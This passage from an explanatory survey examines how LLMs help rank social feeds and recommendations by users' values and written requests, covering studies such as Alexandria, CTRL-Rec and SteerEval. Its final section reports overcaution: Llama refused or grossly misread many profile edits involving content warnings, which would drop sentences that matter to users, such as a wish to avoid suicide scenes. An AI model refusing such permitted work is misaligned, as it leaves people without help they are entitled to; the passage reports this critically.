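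*SparkMe* (2026), which describes an AI interviewer, defines a leading question as one that introduces new content, takes something for granted or evaluates the person's answer. By that definition, an interviewer that offers examples asks leading questions on purpose. An interviewer can more easily avoid evaluating answers, but the chatbot studied in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) often evaluated them. About a third of its turns acknowledged or restated an answer, and only 5 per cent pressed for more detail. If an interviewer praises Ines's first idea, she may be less likely to take it back.

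*LLMREI* (2025), a study of chatbots that interview people about the software they need, suggests that more general questions may reduce the interviewer's influence. But when one interviewee said she wasn't sure how customers would make a booking and asked for help, the chatbot supplied its own scenario. Fatigue may add to the problem. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) found that people's typed answers got shorter as long interviews went on, and tired people may be more likely to accept whatever the interviewer offers.

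Li and colleagues checked whether GATE had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after answering GPT-4's questions with the share among people who had written a description instead. They found no sign of a shift. This is somewhat reassuring, but the conversations lasted only five minutes, and the comparison would miss shifts in opposite directions that cancelled out.

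Popowski and colleagues found that people who had been through the interview rated even the posts chosen from their first descriptions lower than the other group did. The researchers suggest that the interview made them more demanding. But they saw the two feeds side by side, so the feed based on their first descriptions may also have looked worse next to a better one.

A more direct test would vary the suggestions at random. Suppose the interviewer mentions puns to half of the users, and 60 per cent of them ask for puns, compared with 25 per cent of the rest. Both groups later rate the same puns, mixed in with other posts. These invented results would have different explanations:

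| Like the puns after the suggestion | Like the puns without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | The suggestion reminded people of something they already liked |
| 25% | 25% | The suggestion led people to request something they didn't want |
| 60% | 25% | The suggestion changed their taste, or at least their ratings |

Asking for the ratings again a month later would show whether a change in taste lasted.

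Researchers could also compare AI interviewers with human ones, who make suggestions too. *Can AI interview?* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to an AI or human interviewer, with the same instructions and chat window. Participants knew which kind of interviewer they had, so any difference could partly reflect their expectations.

In the meantime, a designer can have the interviewer ask Ines for her own examples before it offers any. The app can also keep her original words next to the finished specification and mark the rules that began as the interviewer's suggestions, so she knows which ones to check first.

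## How does a system score and rank posts by values?

The specification that an interviewer writes for Ines fits only her, so an LLM has to read every post again for each new user. With a fixed list of values, such as Schwartz's 19, an LLM can rate each post once for every value. An app can then rank the post for any number of people by multiplying each rating by the weight a person gives that value and adding the results. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a system of this kind for X and tested it on people's own feeds.

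### Scoring the posts

Their program sends GPT-4o the text of a post, any images, and the titles and descriptions of links. The prompt contains definitions of the 19 values, two posts that the researchers rated themselves, and an instruction to rate each value from 0 to 6. GPT-4o rates all the values together because they are related in Schwartz's theory.

In one of the two example posts, the author films people in a war zone who are afraid of snipers and reports that a child carrying a white flag has died. The researchers gave the post 6 for caring and 5 for equality. Those scores fairly reflect what the author cares about, but someone who gives caring more weight, hoping for a gentler feed, may not expect such posts.

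GPT-4o gives a score of 0 both to posts that have nothing to do with a value and to posts that oppose it. For example, a weather forecast and a rant against church weddings both get 0 for tradition. So a user who turns tradition up to 1 can't push the rant below the forecast unless the rant also expresses a value the user has turned down.

The system then adds up each post's weighted scores, as Ines's app did, and ranks the posts by their totals. Suppose a user named Omar is tired of reading about promotions. He sets caring to 1, achievement to −0.5 and humility to 0.25, and leaves the other sliders at 0.

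| Post | Caring | Achievement | Humility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman thanks her nurses and mentions her promotion | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| A volunteer plays down his part in a rescue | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| A weather forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A company founder celebrates record sales | 0 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 |

The first two posts tie, so the system keeps them in the order X had chosen. Omar could put the volunteer first by raising his weight for humility to 0.5, which would raise that post's score to 4. The tie would also break if GPT-4o rated the woman's post 5 for caring instead of 4. A one-point error on caring changes a post's score four times as much as a one-point error on humility, so the model's accuracy matters most on the values a user weights most heavily.

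### How accurate are the scores?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with human ratings of 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average. Each person's ratings typically differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07 points.

GPT-4o's advantage over people in this test comes partly from how they are compared. Suppose four people rate a post 5, 4, 2 and 1 for caring, and GPT-4o gives it a 4. The consensus is 3, so GPT-4o is off by 1. On average, each person is off by 2 from the mean of the other three. A model can beat the individuals by staying near the middle when they disagree. The test shows that GPT-4o is a reasonable substitute for an average reader, but Omar may not be an average reader.

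GPT-4o did slightly worse than a single person on stimulation, achievement and personal security. It outperformed a single person most on caring, with an average error of 1.31 compared with 1.62.

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues tested newer models on a related task. They gave 21 LLMs 1,000 short Russian texts and asked which of Schwartz's ten original values each text mainly expressed. The 20 models that reliably followed the answer format chose the expected value 68 per cent of the time, and the best, Gemma-4-26B, did so 86 per cent of the time. Two human raters agreed with each other on 62 per cent of the texts. But this comparison favours the models, because the researchers had kept only texts on which two other models agreed.

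About half of the errors were confusions between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle. The models labelled 30 per cent of the texts about concern for all people, which includes equality, as being about care for people close to oneself. They might make this error with a demand for equal access to hospitals, for example. They made the opposite error with only 3 per cent of the texts about care for people close to oneself.

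The effect of such a mistake on a feed depends on the user's weights. If a user has set both caring and equality to 1, a post that gets 5 for caring when it should get 5 for equality keeps the same total. Omar has left equality at 0, so the same mistake raises the post's total from 0 to 5, above every post in his table.

### Can people recognise a feed ranked by their values?

A feed shows many posts at once, so some scoring errors may not matter. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues therefore tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by one of their values. In March 2025, 141 American X users installed a browser extension that collected posts from their For You feeds, and filled in the 57-item questionnaire. Each person then did four trials. In each, the system ranked about 270 posts from the person's feed by one of their most important values. The person saw the top 20 next to the top 20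 in X's own order, without labels, and chose the feed with more content reflecting that value.

The 141 people chose correctly in 76.1 per cent of trials, and 52 of them got all four right. If they had all guessed, about nine would have done so.

In July 2025 the researchers gave another 250 people the sliders. Participants could move one to five sliders, or all 19, depending on their group, and they saw the feed change as they moved them. The system then applied their settings to four new sets of posts, and participants had to pick out the feed that followed those settings. Those who had changed one slider were right 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who had changed several.

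People who can't tell the feeds apart still choose correctly half the time. Assuming that participants either knew the answer or guessed, these rates imply the following:

| How the system ranked the feed | Correct choices | Trials in which people knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| By one value from the questionnaire | 76.1% | 52% |
| By one slider | 72.6% | 45% |
| By several sliders | 61.5% | 23% |

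Some values were much easier to recognise than others. In the first experiment, people were right in 90 per cent of trials for caring and 89 per cent for equality, but only 62 per cent for independent action. For not upsetting others, they were right in 47 per cent, no better than guessing, though this figure rests on just 17 trials. Some values are harder to understand, and X's feed already has many posts about stimulation and pleasure, so ranking by those two values may not change it much.

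When only one slider is set, its direction affects the order of posts but its strength doesn't, which may have made the second experiment harder. Settings of 0.25 and 1 give the same order because changing the setting scales every post's score by the same factor. If someone turns a value down, all the posts that don't express it tie at 0 and keep X's order. With a rare value, such as protecting nature, the result can be almost identical to X's own feed, and nobody could reliably tell the two apart.

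Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the drop from one slider to several occurs because people find it harder to keep several values in mind. Adding up scores may also contribute, because it favours posts that express several values weakly. If a user sets four values to 1, a post that scores 2 for each of them gets 8 and beats a post that scores 6 for only one. The top of the feed may then contain few posts that clearly express any of the four.

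The researchers tested for this drop between one slider and several only after seeing that recognition didn't fall steadily with each additional slider, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, though a pilot study had shown the same pattern. People with all 19 sliders did about as well as those with a few, at 61 per cent, and didn't find the controls significantly more demanding. Some participants complained of too many options, while others were annoyed that they could change only two or five.

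In a smaller check, the researchers replaced X's feed with a random shuffle of the same posts. The 37 people with all 19 sliders picked out the value-ranked feed 69 per cent of the time. This may mean that X's ranking already reflects users' values slightly, which would make X's feed harder than a shuffled one to tell apart from a value-ranked feed.

### How people used the sliders

Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the correlation between a person's settings and their questionnaire scores averaged 0.39 and was positive for 94 per cent. With an average correlation of that size, many settings could still have little to do with the person's values.

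Thirteen other people thought aloud while they used the sliders, and some had particular topics in mind. One turned up achievement to get more posts about AI, which worked and also brought up a motivational speaker the participant liked. Another cared about protecting nature but turned that slider down, because on X people would "just amplify the worst part" of such discussions. If the system had relied on a questionnaire about this person's life, it would have shown them more posts about nature when they wanted fewer.

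The order of posts in the value-ranked feeds was almost unrelated to X's order. The average rank correlation was 0.06, which means that any two posts appeared in the same order in both feeds about 53 per cent of the time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. But a random shuffle would also have a correlation near zero with X's order, so the low correlation doesn't show that the new order is any better. The evidence that the new order is related to the settings comes from the recognition experiments.

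Posts about the interests of others gained most from the new ranking, and posts about personal success and status gained much less. All four groups of values became more prominent, probably because posts that express no values usually move down in the ranking.

The researchers asked participants which feed followed their settings, but never which one they would rather read, so the experiments don't show whether people liked their new feeds. Someone could recognise the feed that matched their settings and still dislike it. Each participant also used the system only once, so we don't know whether anyone would keep using it or be better off after a month.

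*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a browser extension with 15 people who watched YouTube Shorts over ten days. The extension used preferences such as "more scientific fun facts" instead of Schwartz's values. For one group, it asked about videos as people watched and kept adjusting the feed. The other group had to change their settings and start each adjustment themselves. The researchers counted 49 per cent of the videos in the first group's feeds as ones people wanted to see, compared with 20 per cent in the second group's. People in the first group refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, while those in the second group hardly ever did.

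The same could happen to sliders that people set once. X would keep learning from their clicks, and the value ranking can only reorder the posts X supplies. Barua and colleagues came closer to measuring satisfaction, but people can want to see a video and be no better off for having watched it.

### Nineteen values or seventy-eight?

Ines can't use Schwartz's sliders to ask for humour specifically, because the nearest value is pleasure, which also covers food, holidays and much else. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead offers users of X a library of 78 values, including "Adding humor", "Wisdom" and "Cheerful".

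The researchers started with 145 values from six sources. Three were well-known theories, including Rokeach's list and Maslow's hierarchy of needs. The others dealt with online platforms, including a list by Stray and colleagues. The researchers removed values that a single post can't express, such as a feed's diversity or the user's control over the recommender, and values that depended too heavily on personal taste. That left 111. They then merged values that tended to occur in the same posts, with a correlation of at least 0.6, and ended up with 78.

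A new user first sees five very different values and can turn each one up or down. The extension then suggests ten more that resemble the user's choices, and the user can search the rest of the library at any time. GPT-4o-mini rates posts on each value the user has picked as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong), and the extension ranks them with the same weighted sum as before. Each batch of about 70 posts takes five to ten seconds, much of it spent waiting for X.

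Kolluri and colleagues checked the ratings for 12 of the values, with 30 posts per value and five people rating each post. In 81 per cent of cases, GPT-4o-mini agreed with them about whether a value was present. Its average error was 0.45 points on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.61 for a single person. An error of 0.45 is large on that scale, but the researchers chose posts with a mix of ratings, which makes the test harder than one in which most posts don't express the value.

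Three LLMs also judged which feed in each pair followed the user's settings. They were right 71 per cent of the time, and Gemini and GPT-4o did much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This suggests that the settings affected the feed, but LLMs may detect differences that people miss, or make the same mistakes as GPT-4o-mini.

In interviews, 12 people tried a single source's list of values and then the full library, and ten preferred the library. They liked being able to find a value that matched what they had in mind. But everyone had already practised with the shorter list, which may have made them favour the library.

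The researchers then gave 44 people the full library and 213 people one of the six lists. Those with the full library set weights for 49 per cent of the values on average, or about 38 values each, although they had only ten minutes to adjust their feeds after the first ranking.

Some broad values got lower average weights when people had more values to choose from. "Equality" averaged 0.50 among people who had only the list it came from, and 0.07 among people who had the whole library. Kolluri and colleagues think people replaced it with more specific values, such as "Broadminded" or "Care, compassion, empathy". That seems plausible, since people with the library didn't generally skip more values than the others. But an average near zero could also mean some people turned equality up while others turned it down.

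People given a single list also named values they felt were missing. The library contained 55 of the 84 they mentioned, or 65 per cent. It lacked the pursuit of great wealth, for example, which is in Schwartz's list of 19. Even a large library can have gaps, because it depends on what its sources happened to cover. Schwartz's list aims to cover the main human motives, and his circle of values helps to show what is missing.

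A large library also makes it easy to count the same thing several times. Suppose Ines sets "Adding humor" to 1, and "Helpful", "True friendship" and "Care, compassion, empathy" to 0.5 each. A joke that scores 2 for humour gets 1 × 2 = 2 points. A post about neighbours who help a sick friend scores 2 for each of the other three values and gets 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 points. It ranks above the joke, although she gave humour twice the weight of any other value. The merging step was meant to reduce such overlaps, but it kept values separate if their correlation was below 0.6. Schwartz's neighbouring values overlap too, but there are fewer of them.

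The circle also shows which values tend to conflict, so an app could use it to warn someone who turns up both tradition and stimulation that few posts will satisfy both. Kolluri and colleagues' library doesn't record these conflicts. Letting anyone add a value to the library is also risky, as they point out, because people may add "football" and turn it into a list of topics.

Neither experiment compared the library with Schwartz's sliders. A reasonable compromise might start with Schwartz's four broad groups, let users open each one to find more specific values, and list things like humour separately. The app could then keep each group's total weight the same no matter how many of its values the user turned on.

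### When readers disagree about a post

More sliders don't help if the user and the LLM see different values in the same post. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes a post pointing out that not every disability is visible. All the raters saw equality in it and none saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some thought the post strongly expressed humility, as a reminder not to judge people too quickly, while others saw none.

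To find out how common this is, the researchers had 1,079 Americans each rate 30 posts for the 19 values. The 5,211 posts came from real X feeds. Participants first had to practise on posts with obvious values and pass a short test. The researchers then measured how similarly pairs of ratings for the same post ordered the values, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| One person's ratings compared with | Average correlation |
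|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, with extra training | 0.294 |
| GPT-4o, with extra training and adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

All these numbers are low, partly because the measure is strict. If two people each see only a trace of one value in a post, but each sees a different value, the correlation is slightly negative, even though 17 of their 19 ratings match. If neither sees any values, they agree completely, but the calculation has to leave the post out. The numbers are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for judging how good any of them is.

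GPT-4o agreed with individual people less than they agreed with each other, although Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had found it closer to the consensus than a single person was. Both findings can be true because a model that stays near the average will be close to the consensus but may still get the order of values wrong for each reader.

People disagreed most about humility, caring and dependability, and least about personal security, power and wealth. They may have agreed more on the last three partly because posts rarely express them, and a 0 is easy to agree on. The disagreement about caring is more surprising, because people recognised feeds ranked by caring 90 per cent of the time. It seems that disagreements about single posts can average out over 20 posts. This doesn't help a filter, because it decides about each post separately.

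The disagreements also followed a pattern. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, wealth and independent thought, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. If so, a shared model will tend to miss a value in some posts where the people who hold it most strongly would see it.

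Suppose a scientist posts that she has won a prize and thanks her team at length. Omar finds the post humble and would rate it 5 for humility, while Ines finds it boastful and would rate it 0. A shared model trained on average ratings gives it 3. If both users have set their humility sliders to 1, the post ranks too low for Omar and too high for Ines, and no slider setting fixes this, as with the sarcastic post about the closed cycle path.

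Epstein and colleagues solve this by learning how each person reads posts. They first had 51 people rate the same 30 posts for every value, then looked for the combinations of post and value that best captured the differences between people. This produced 25 questions, such as how much a given post reflects caring. Each new user answers these questions once, and a statistical model combines the answers with GPT-4o's scores to predict which values that user would see in any other post.

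Extra training on 600 posts on which people largely agreed raised the correlation from 0.165 to 0.294. The personal adjustment then raised it to 0.334, a gain about a third as large. Designers therefore seem better off improving the shared model first, which also requires no effort from users. Newer models may need less extra training than GPT-4o did. But no shared model can give both Omar and Ines the right score for the scientist's post.

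Twenty-five more questions would be a lot for someone who has just finished a 57-item questionnaire. An app could spread them out and ask about posts as the user reads, but it would have to word them carefully. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest a button for posts that fit the user's values. If Ines doesn't press it under the scientist's post, the app can't tell whether she dislikes humility or doesn't see any in the post. It could find out by asking, "Does this post express humility?"

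### Should every value count every time?

Someone's most important value may have nothing to do with the matter at hand. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) compared an advice chatbot that received the user's whole value profile with one that received only the values relevant to the question.

To choose those values, an LLM rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this by the value's importance to the user, taken from the 57-item questionnaire and centred. It keeps the two values with the highest products. Suppose a user asks whether to leave the family bakery for a better-paid job in another city. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

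| Value | Importance to the user | Relevance to the question | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting nature | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tradition | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Independent action | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Caring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Wealth | −0.7 | 1 | −0.7 |

The chatbot learns that tradition and independent action matter to this user and that wealth also matters, but less. It gets no information about nature, the user's most important value.

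Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this with the profiles of 152 real people and questions that LLMs had written to bring values into conflict. Another LLM rated the values in each answer, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the user's priorities. With Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.372 when the chatbot was given the selected values and 0.292 when it was given the full profile. It was 0.131 when the chatbot had no information about the user, and adding the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics hardly raised it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the gap was larger, with correlations of 0.354 for the selected values and 0.214 for the full profile.

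Human readers rated the presence of the selected values slightly higher in answers written with those values than in answers written without any profile (4.62 compared with 4.44, on a scale from 1 to 6). The comparison with the full profile doesn't isolate the effect of using fewer values, because only the shorter prompt named values to play down. When the researchers removed that instruction, the answers fitted users' priorities less well.

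All the methods did worst with users who put achievement, power or wealth first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that training makes the models cautious and considerate by default, and so better at writing for people who value caring. A feed shouldn't have quite the same problem, since the LLM only has to recognise ambition in other people's posts.

The main result doesn't carry over directly to feeds either. A weighted sum already ignores values that a post doesn't express, because any weight times 0 is 0. In Omar's feed, his setting for humility doesn't affect the score of the founder's post about sales figures. The advice to select values applies more to systems that give an LLM the user's whole profile in words and ask how well a post fits. A strong but irrelevant preference could distract the LLM, so picking out the relevant ones first might help.

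Selection in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system also relies on relevance scores that are the same for every user, even though one person may see the question about the bakery as a matter of tradition and another as a matter of caring for ageing parents.

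## How can a written request steer a large recommender?

Like the value sliders, a written request can do little if it only reorders what retrieval has already picked. If Ines, who usually watches jazz and comedy, asks a video service for history programmes, only two of the thousand candidates retrieved for her might be about history, even though the service has thousands of history programmes.

Her request therefore has to affect retrieval, where an LLM would be far too slow to read every item. Even at a hundred videos a second, it would need 28 hours to get through ten million.

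### Having the LLM do its reading in advance

Carroll and colleagues avoid this problem in CTRL-Rec by having LLMs judge a sample of items against invented requests, then training much faster models to imitate those judgements. They built the system for films, using MovieLens, a public collection of about 32 million ratings of 87,000 films.

Claude 3.5 wrote a summary of each film, covering its plot, themes, tone and likely audience. Gemini 2.5 Flash then made up ten kinds of request, including requests for a single evening (such as wanting a good cry), standing rules, hopes of developing a new taste, and logical conditions (such as horror from the 1990s without zombies). Llama 3.1 70B rated how well randomly chosen films matched these requests, from 1 to 5. The researchers scored each film by averaging the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave each one. For example,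 a film with a 0.6 probability of a 4 and a 0.4 probability of a 5 scored 4.4.

The resulting 220,000 scores served as training data for two embedding models. One, called f, turns a user's request into a list of numbers, and the other, called g, does the same for a film. Training adjusts both models until multiplying their lists gives roughly the score that Llama gave:

v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

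Here v is how satisfied user u would be with item i, given the request r. The dot is the same multiply-and-add sum used to match a post's value scores to a person's weights. Real lists are long, but suppose each had only two numbers and Ines's request for history became (2, −1). A documentary with the list (0.4, 0.1) would score 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.7. A spy comedy with (0.1, 0.3) would score 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.3 = −0.1.

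The films' lists don't depend on the request, so the system computes them once and stores them. When a request arrives, the system computes one new list and multiplies it by each stored list. For ten million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, the researchers estimate that this method takes at least a hundred million times less computation than having an LLM score every item.

CTRL-Rec probably loses some accuracy because g has to compress each film before any request is made, whereas an LLM that reads a request together with the film's summary can look for exactly what the request mentions. For the request "movies with a green ogre", CTRL-Rec ranked *Shrek 2* and *Shrek* first, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*, although there are more films about Shrek.

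### Combining ranks instead of scores

The match then joins the engagement score, as in Ines's feed, with a weight called w_control. Adding the raw scores worked badly, however. Carroll and colleagues got better results by ranking all the films by engagement, ranking them again by the request, and combining the two ranks. They suspect that the two kinds of score are spread differently between 0 and 1. Four invented films show why that would matter:

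| Film | Engagement score | Match with request | Engagement rank | Request rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spy comedy | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| Jazz film | 0.05 | 0.55 | 2 | 3 |
| War drama | 0.04 | 0.60 | 3 | 2 |
| History documentary | 0.03 | 0.65 | 4 | 1 |

If the system adds raw scores, the spy comedy stays on top until the request counts 5.8 times as much as engagement, because its one very high score outweighs the small differences in match. Adding ranks instead lets the documentary win as soon as the request counts for more than engagement. But ranks don't reflect the size of a difference, and the comedy may be the only one of the four that Ines would watch.

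In their user study, the researchers set w_control to 0.995. If that is the request's share of the total, one place in the request ranking counts as much as 199 places in the engagement ranking. Engagement still matters at that setting because, with 87,000 films, two films can be tens of thousands of places apart. A film ranked 1st for the request and 40,000th for engagement scores 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 40,000 ≈ 201. A film ranked 150th for the request and 1,000th for engagement scores about 154, which places it higher because lower scores are better. Past behaviour therefore still helps to choose among the many films that fit a broad request.

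### How far can a request move the recommendations?

In one test of CTRL-Rec, the goal was to turn one MovieLens user's ten recommendations into another's. A simulated user first applied the best filters for genre and decade, the two controls that the film site Letterboxd offers. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the recommendations with the target and wrote a request to bring them closer, with up to three attempts from each starting point.

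Filters alone closed much of the gap. Requests closed about 30 per cent of the remaining gap when the two people's recommendations started out similar, and up to about 45 per cent when they started further apart. But Gemini had access to the target, and the researchers counted its best attempt. A real user has only a vague idea of the ideal list and may give up after one try.

The researchers also recruited 19 Letterboxd users, who spent eight minutes looking for films with the filters alone and eight minutes with the filters and CTRL-Rec. The order varied from person to person.

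| | Filters only | Filters and CTRL-Rec |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (1–7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Control over recommendations (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort (1–7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Films already watched | 15% | 5% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "Interested" could be due to chance. Carroll and colleagues conclude that requests improved control without reducing engagement, although 19 people are too few to rule out a moderate reduction. The drop in already-watched films is a clearer gain, since a film someone has seen but forgotten to mark is a wasted recommendation.

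Participants didn't always want precision. One began with a detailed request, then made it vague because she didn't want to get exactly what she had asked for. Another thought of asking the system for films to watch with a group of friends who were all doing PhDs and liked science fiction, a request that one person's click history couldn't cover.

Film lovers who keep viewing diaries are unusually good at describing films, and the LLMs had probably read about most of these films in training. A social feed would be harder because the LLMs wouldn't have read anything about new posts. Like the interview system, CTRL-Rec can't keep a balance, such as half documentaries and half comedies.

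### A profile that people can read

With CTRL-Rec, what the recommender learns from a person's behaviour stays in numbers that the person can't read. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing those numbers with text. A system would write a short summary of someone's interests, let them edit it, and recommend items based only on the summary, so they could see everything the recommender used.

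In one invented example, a user disliked *The Hangover*, and the system writes in their profile that they don't like romantic comedies. The user corrects it to say that they disliked the drunken behaviour and that more refined romantic comedies are fine. The system then includes *Roman Holiday* in its recommendations. With ratings alone, the same correction might require rating dozens of films. New users could also write a profile before rating anything, and people could take their profiles from one service to another.

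Radlinski and colleagues also saw difficulties with written profiles. A longer profile captures more of a person's taste, but fewer people will bother to check it. A short text can't list every film someone has seen, so the system may need a separate record to avoid recommending them. People who edited their keyword profiles in early document-filtering systems had also failed to improve their results.

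In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind from reviews of films and hotels. For each person, it picked the five features that seemed to matter most, such as a hotel's pool, based on how often the person mentioned them and how strongly they affected the person's ratings. Llama 2 or Mistral then turned some of the reviews into a paragraph. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned to predict the person's star ratings from this paragraph and an item's title.

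For films, the profile-based system's predictions were off by 0.68 stars on average, compared with 0.69 for a standard method that used each person's whole history. The profile-based system made somewhat more large errors, but it did well given that it used only a paragraph about each person.

The researchers then simulated edits by having Mistral add a liking for a feature to the profiles of 200 people who hadn't mentioned it. The system ranked 100 items with the feature and 100 without it. The share of matching items in the top ten rose for every feature. Changing a liking into a dislike had only a minor effect. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which the average rating was 4 out of 5 and most profiles mentioned no dislikes.

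### When an edit changes every rating alike

Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, repeated this work and confirmed the accuracy of the predictions but not the effect of the edits. To test the edits, they replaced a profile of someone who likes romantic comedies with a request for crime and mystery thrillers, and had the model rate 330 films under both profiles.

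| Films | Change in predicted rating |
|---|---|
| 110 crime films | +0.086 stars |
| 110 action films | +0.066 stars |
| 110 romances | +0.059 stars |

The new profile raised the ratings of all three groups, and the differences between them were small enough to be chance. Crime films rose from 28 to 30 per cent of the top 50. The researchers then directly shifted the model's internal representation of the profile from romance towards crime. A separate test of that representation classified the user as a crime fan with near certainty, but the crime films moved by at most 0.2 places out of 330.

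Mamie and van den Bergh attribute the failure to the model's training, in which it learned to predict star ratings only for films that people had chosen and reviewed. It could do that fairly well by estimating how generous each person is and how good each film is. Suppose the average rating is 4, a profile reads like that of someone who usually gives half a star more, and a film usually gets 0.3 stars less. The model can predict 4 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 4.2 without estimating how well this film suits this person. Editing the profile may make the person seem more or less generous, but that changes every film's predicted rating by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

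The accuracy tests hadn't revealed this because the model only had to order films a person had already picked. The researchers therefore mixed one film a person had reviewed with 99 the person hadn't. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the profile model scored between 0.51 and 0.54. Ordering the films by popularity scored 0.70, and a standard method that learns to rank films scored 0.81.

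These results are hard to reconcile with the rise in matching items that Ramos and colleagues reported. The reproduction's edits involved only three profiles, all written by the researchers, so editing other profiles might have more effect. Still, a designer can't assume that recommendations follow a profile just because it is readable and the predicted ratings are accurate.

*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) connects the profile to a recommender that already ranks a whole catalogue. Its system also works from the items themselves instead of reviews. One model describes each piece of clothing from its photograph, each film from its trailer or each song from its sound, without being given the item's name. A text model summarises the descriptions of the items a person has chosen. An embedding model then learns to turn that summary into numbers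 close to those the existing recommender uses for the same person.

Adding the readable summary made the recommendations somewhat less accurate. The researchers scored each system by how high it ranked the items people went on to choose. The score fell from 0.515 to 0.496 for the most accurate of their film recommenders, and from 0.452 to 0.327 for one of the music recommenders. The drop may have been larger for music because the sound of a song is harder to put into words than the contents of a trailer.

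An LLM then edited the profiles by adding or removing one genre at a time. The top 20 films generally shifted in the intended direction, though no real users took part. Recommendations were relatively hard to shift towards or away from drama, probably because half the films in the catalogue count as drama. Writing a new profile took about eleven seconds, but the system then needed only about 20 milliseconds to read an edited one and less than a millisecond to rank the films.

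Removing every mention of horror from a profile reduced the number of horror films recommended. Changing "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror" did so reliably only after Öncel and colleagues retrained the system on profiles that included dislikes, which they inferred from ratings of two stars or lower.

### Asking for less

Earlier tests of steerability, meaning how far recommendations change in the direction a user asks for, had mostly used a few film genres, which a service can already offer as buttons. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 genres and added content warnings from Does the Dog Die, a website where people vote on whether a film contains things that upset some viewers. A warning counted as applying to a film if more than 75 per cent of the votes were yes.

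Llama-3.1-8B wrote a profile for each user from 50 films the user had rated. The researchers then added a sentence to the profile, such as "The user does not want to see movies where the dog dies", and compared the order of 100 films before and after the addition. Exactly half of those films were tagged with the content that the sentence mentioned.

They measured the effect with AUC. If every film with the tag is paired with every film without it, AUC is the share of pairs in which the tagged film ranks higher. Suppose the dog dies in two films (D) and not in two others (N). If the order is D, N, D, N, the tagged film ranks higher in three of the four pairs, so AUC is 0.75. If the edit changes the order to N, D, N, D, AUC falls to 0.25, a change (ΔAUC) of −0.50. ΔAUC should be positive when a user asks for more of something and negative when a user asks for less.

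The researchers compared two ways of ranking the films. One compared the embedding of the profile with the embedding of each film's title and description. The other had Llama read the profile and each film's description and predict the film's score.

| Ranking method | ΔAUC when the user asks for more | ΔAUC when the user asks for less |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing embeddings | +0.064 | +0.047 |
| LLM scoring | +0.048 | −0.027 |

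When users asked for less of a kind of film, the embedding method ranked those films higher, by about three quarters as much as when users asked for more. Pairing each of 50 unwanted films with each of 50 others gives 2,500 pairs, and the unwanted film ranked higher in about 118 more of them than before. LLM scoring correctly moved unwanted films down, but only in about 67 pairs, a change few users would notice.

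The effect also varied widely by subject. LLM scoring reduced unwanted films for 76 of 94 tags and worked much better for genres (−0.065) than for content warnings (−0.017). For films in which the dog dies, the change was −0.001, or about three pairs in 2,500.

Llama often lacked the information to identify which films a warning applied to. A film's description usually makes clear whether it is a western, but rarely whether a dog is harmed in it. When the researchers added a note to each description on whether the tag applied, ΔAUC went from −0.017 to −0.172 for warnings and from −0.065 to −0.150 for genres. The notes didn't solve the problem completely, because a perfect ranking would give −0.50 if films with and without the tag started out evenly mixed.

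Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and larger models have learned the plots of many more films. For new or obscure items, though, any model needs the content itself or a reliable label. A film service could look up warnings viewers have already reported instead of relying on what a model learned in training.

The researchers started with 128 content warnings but dropped 53. For each of those 53, more than a quarter of Llama's attempts to edit a profile to reflect the warning contained a refusal or grossly misread it. The researchers think safety training probably caused the refusals, which were especially common for requests to see *more* of something involving prejudice, graphic images or certain mental health topics. Someone who wants to avoid scenes of suicide has a good reason to mention suicide in a profile, and a model that refuses to mention it could leave out the sentence that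 matters most to that person.

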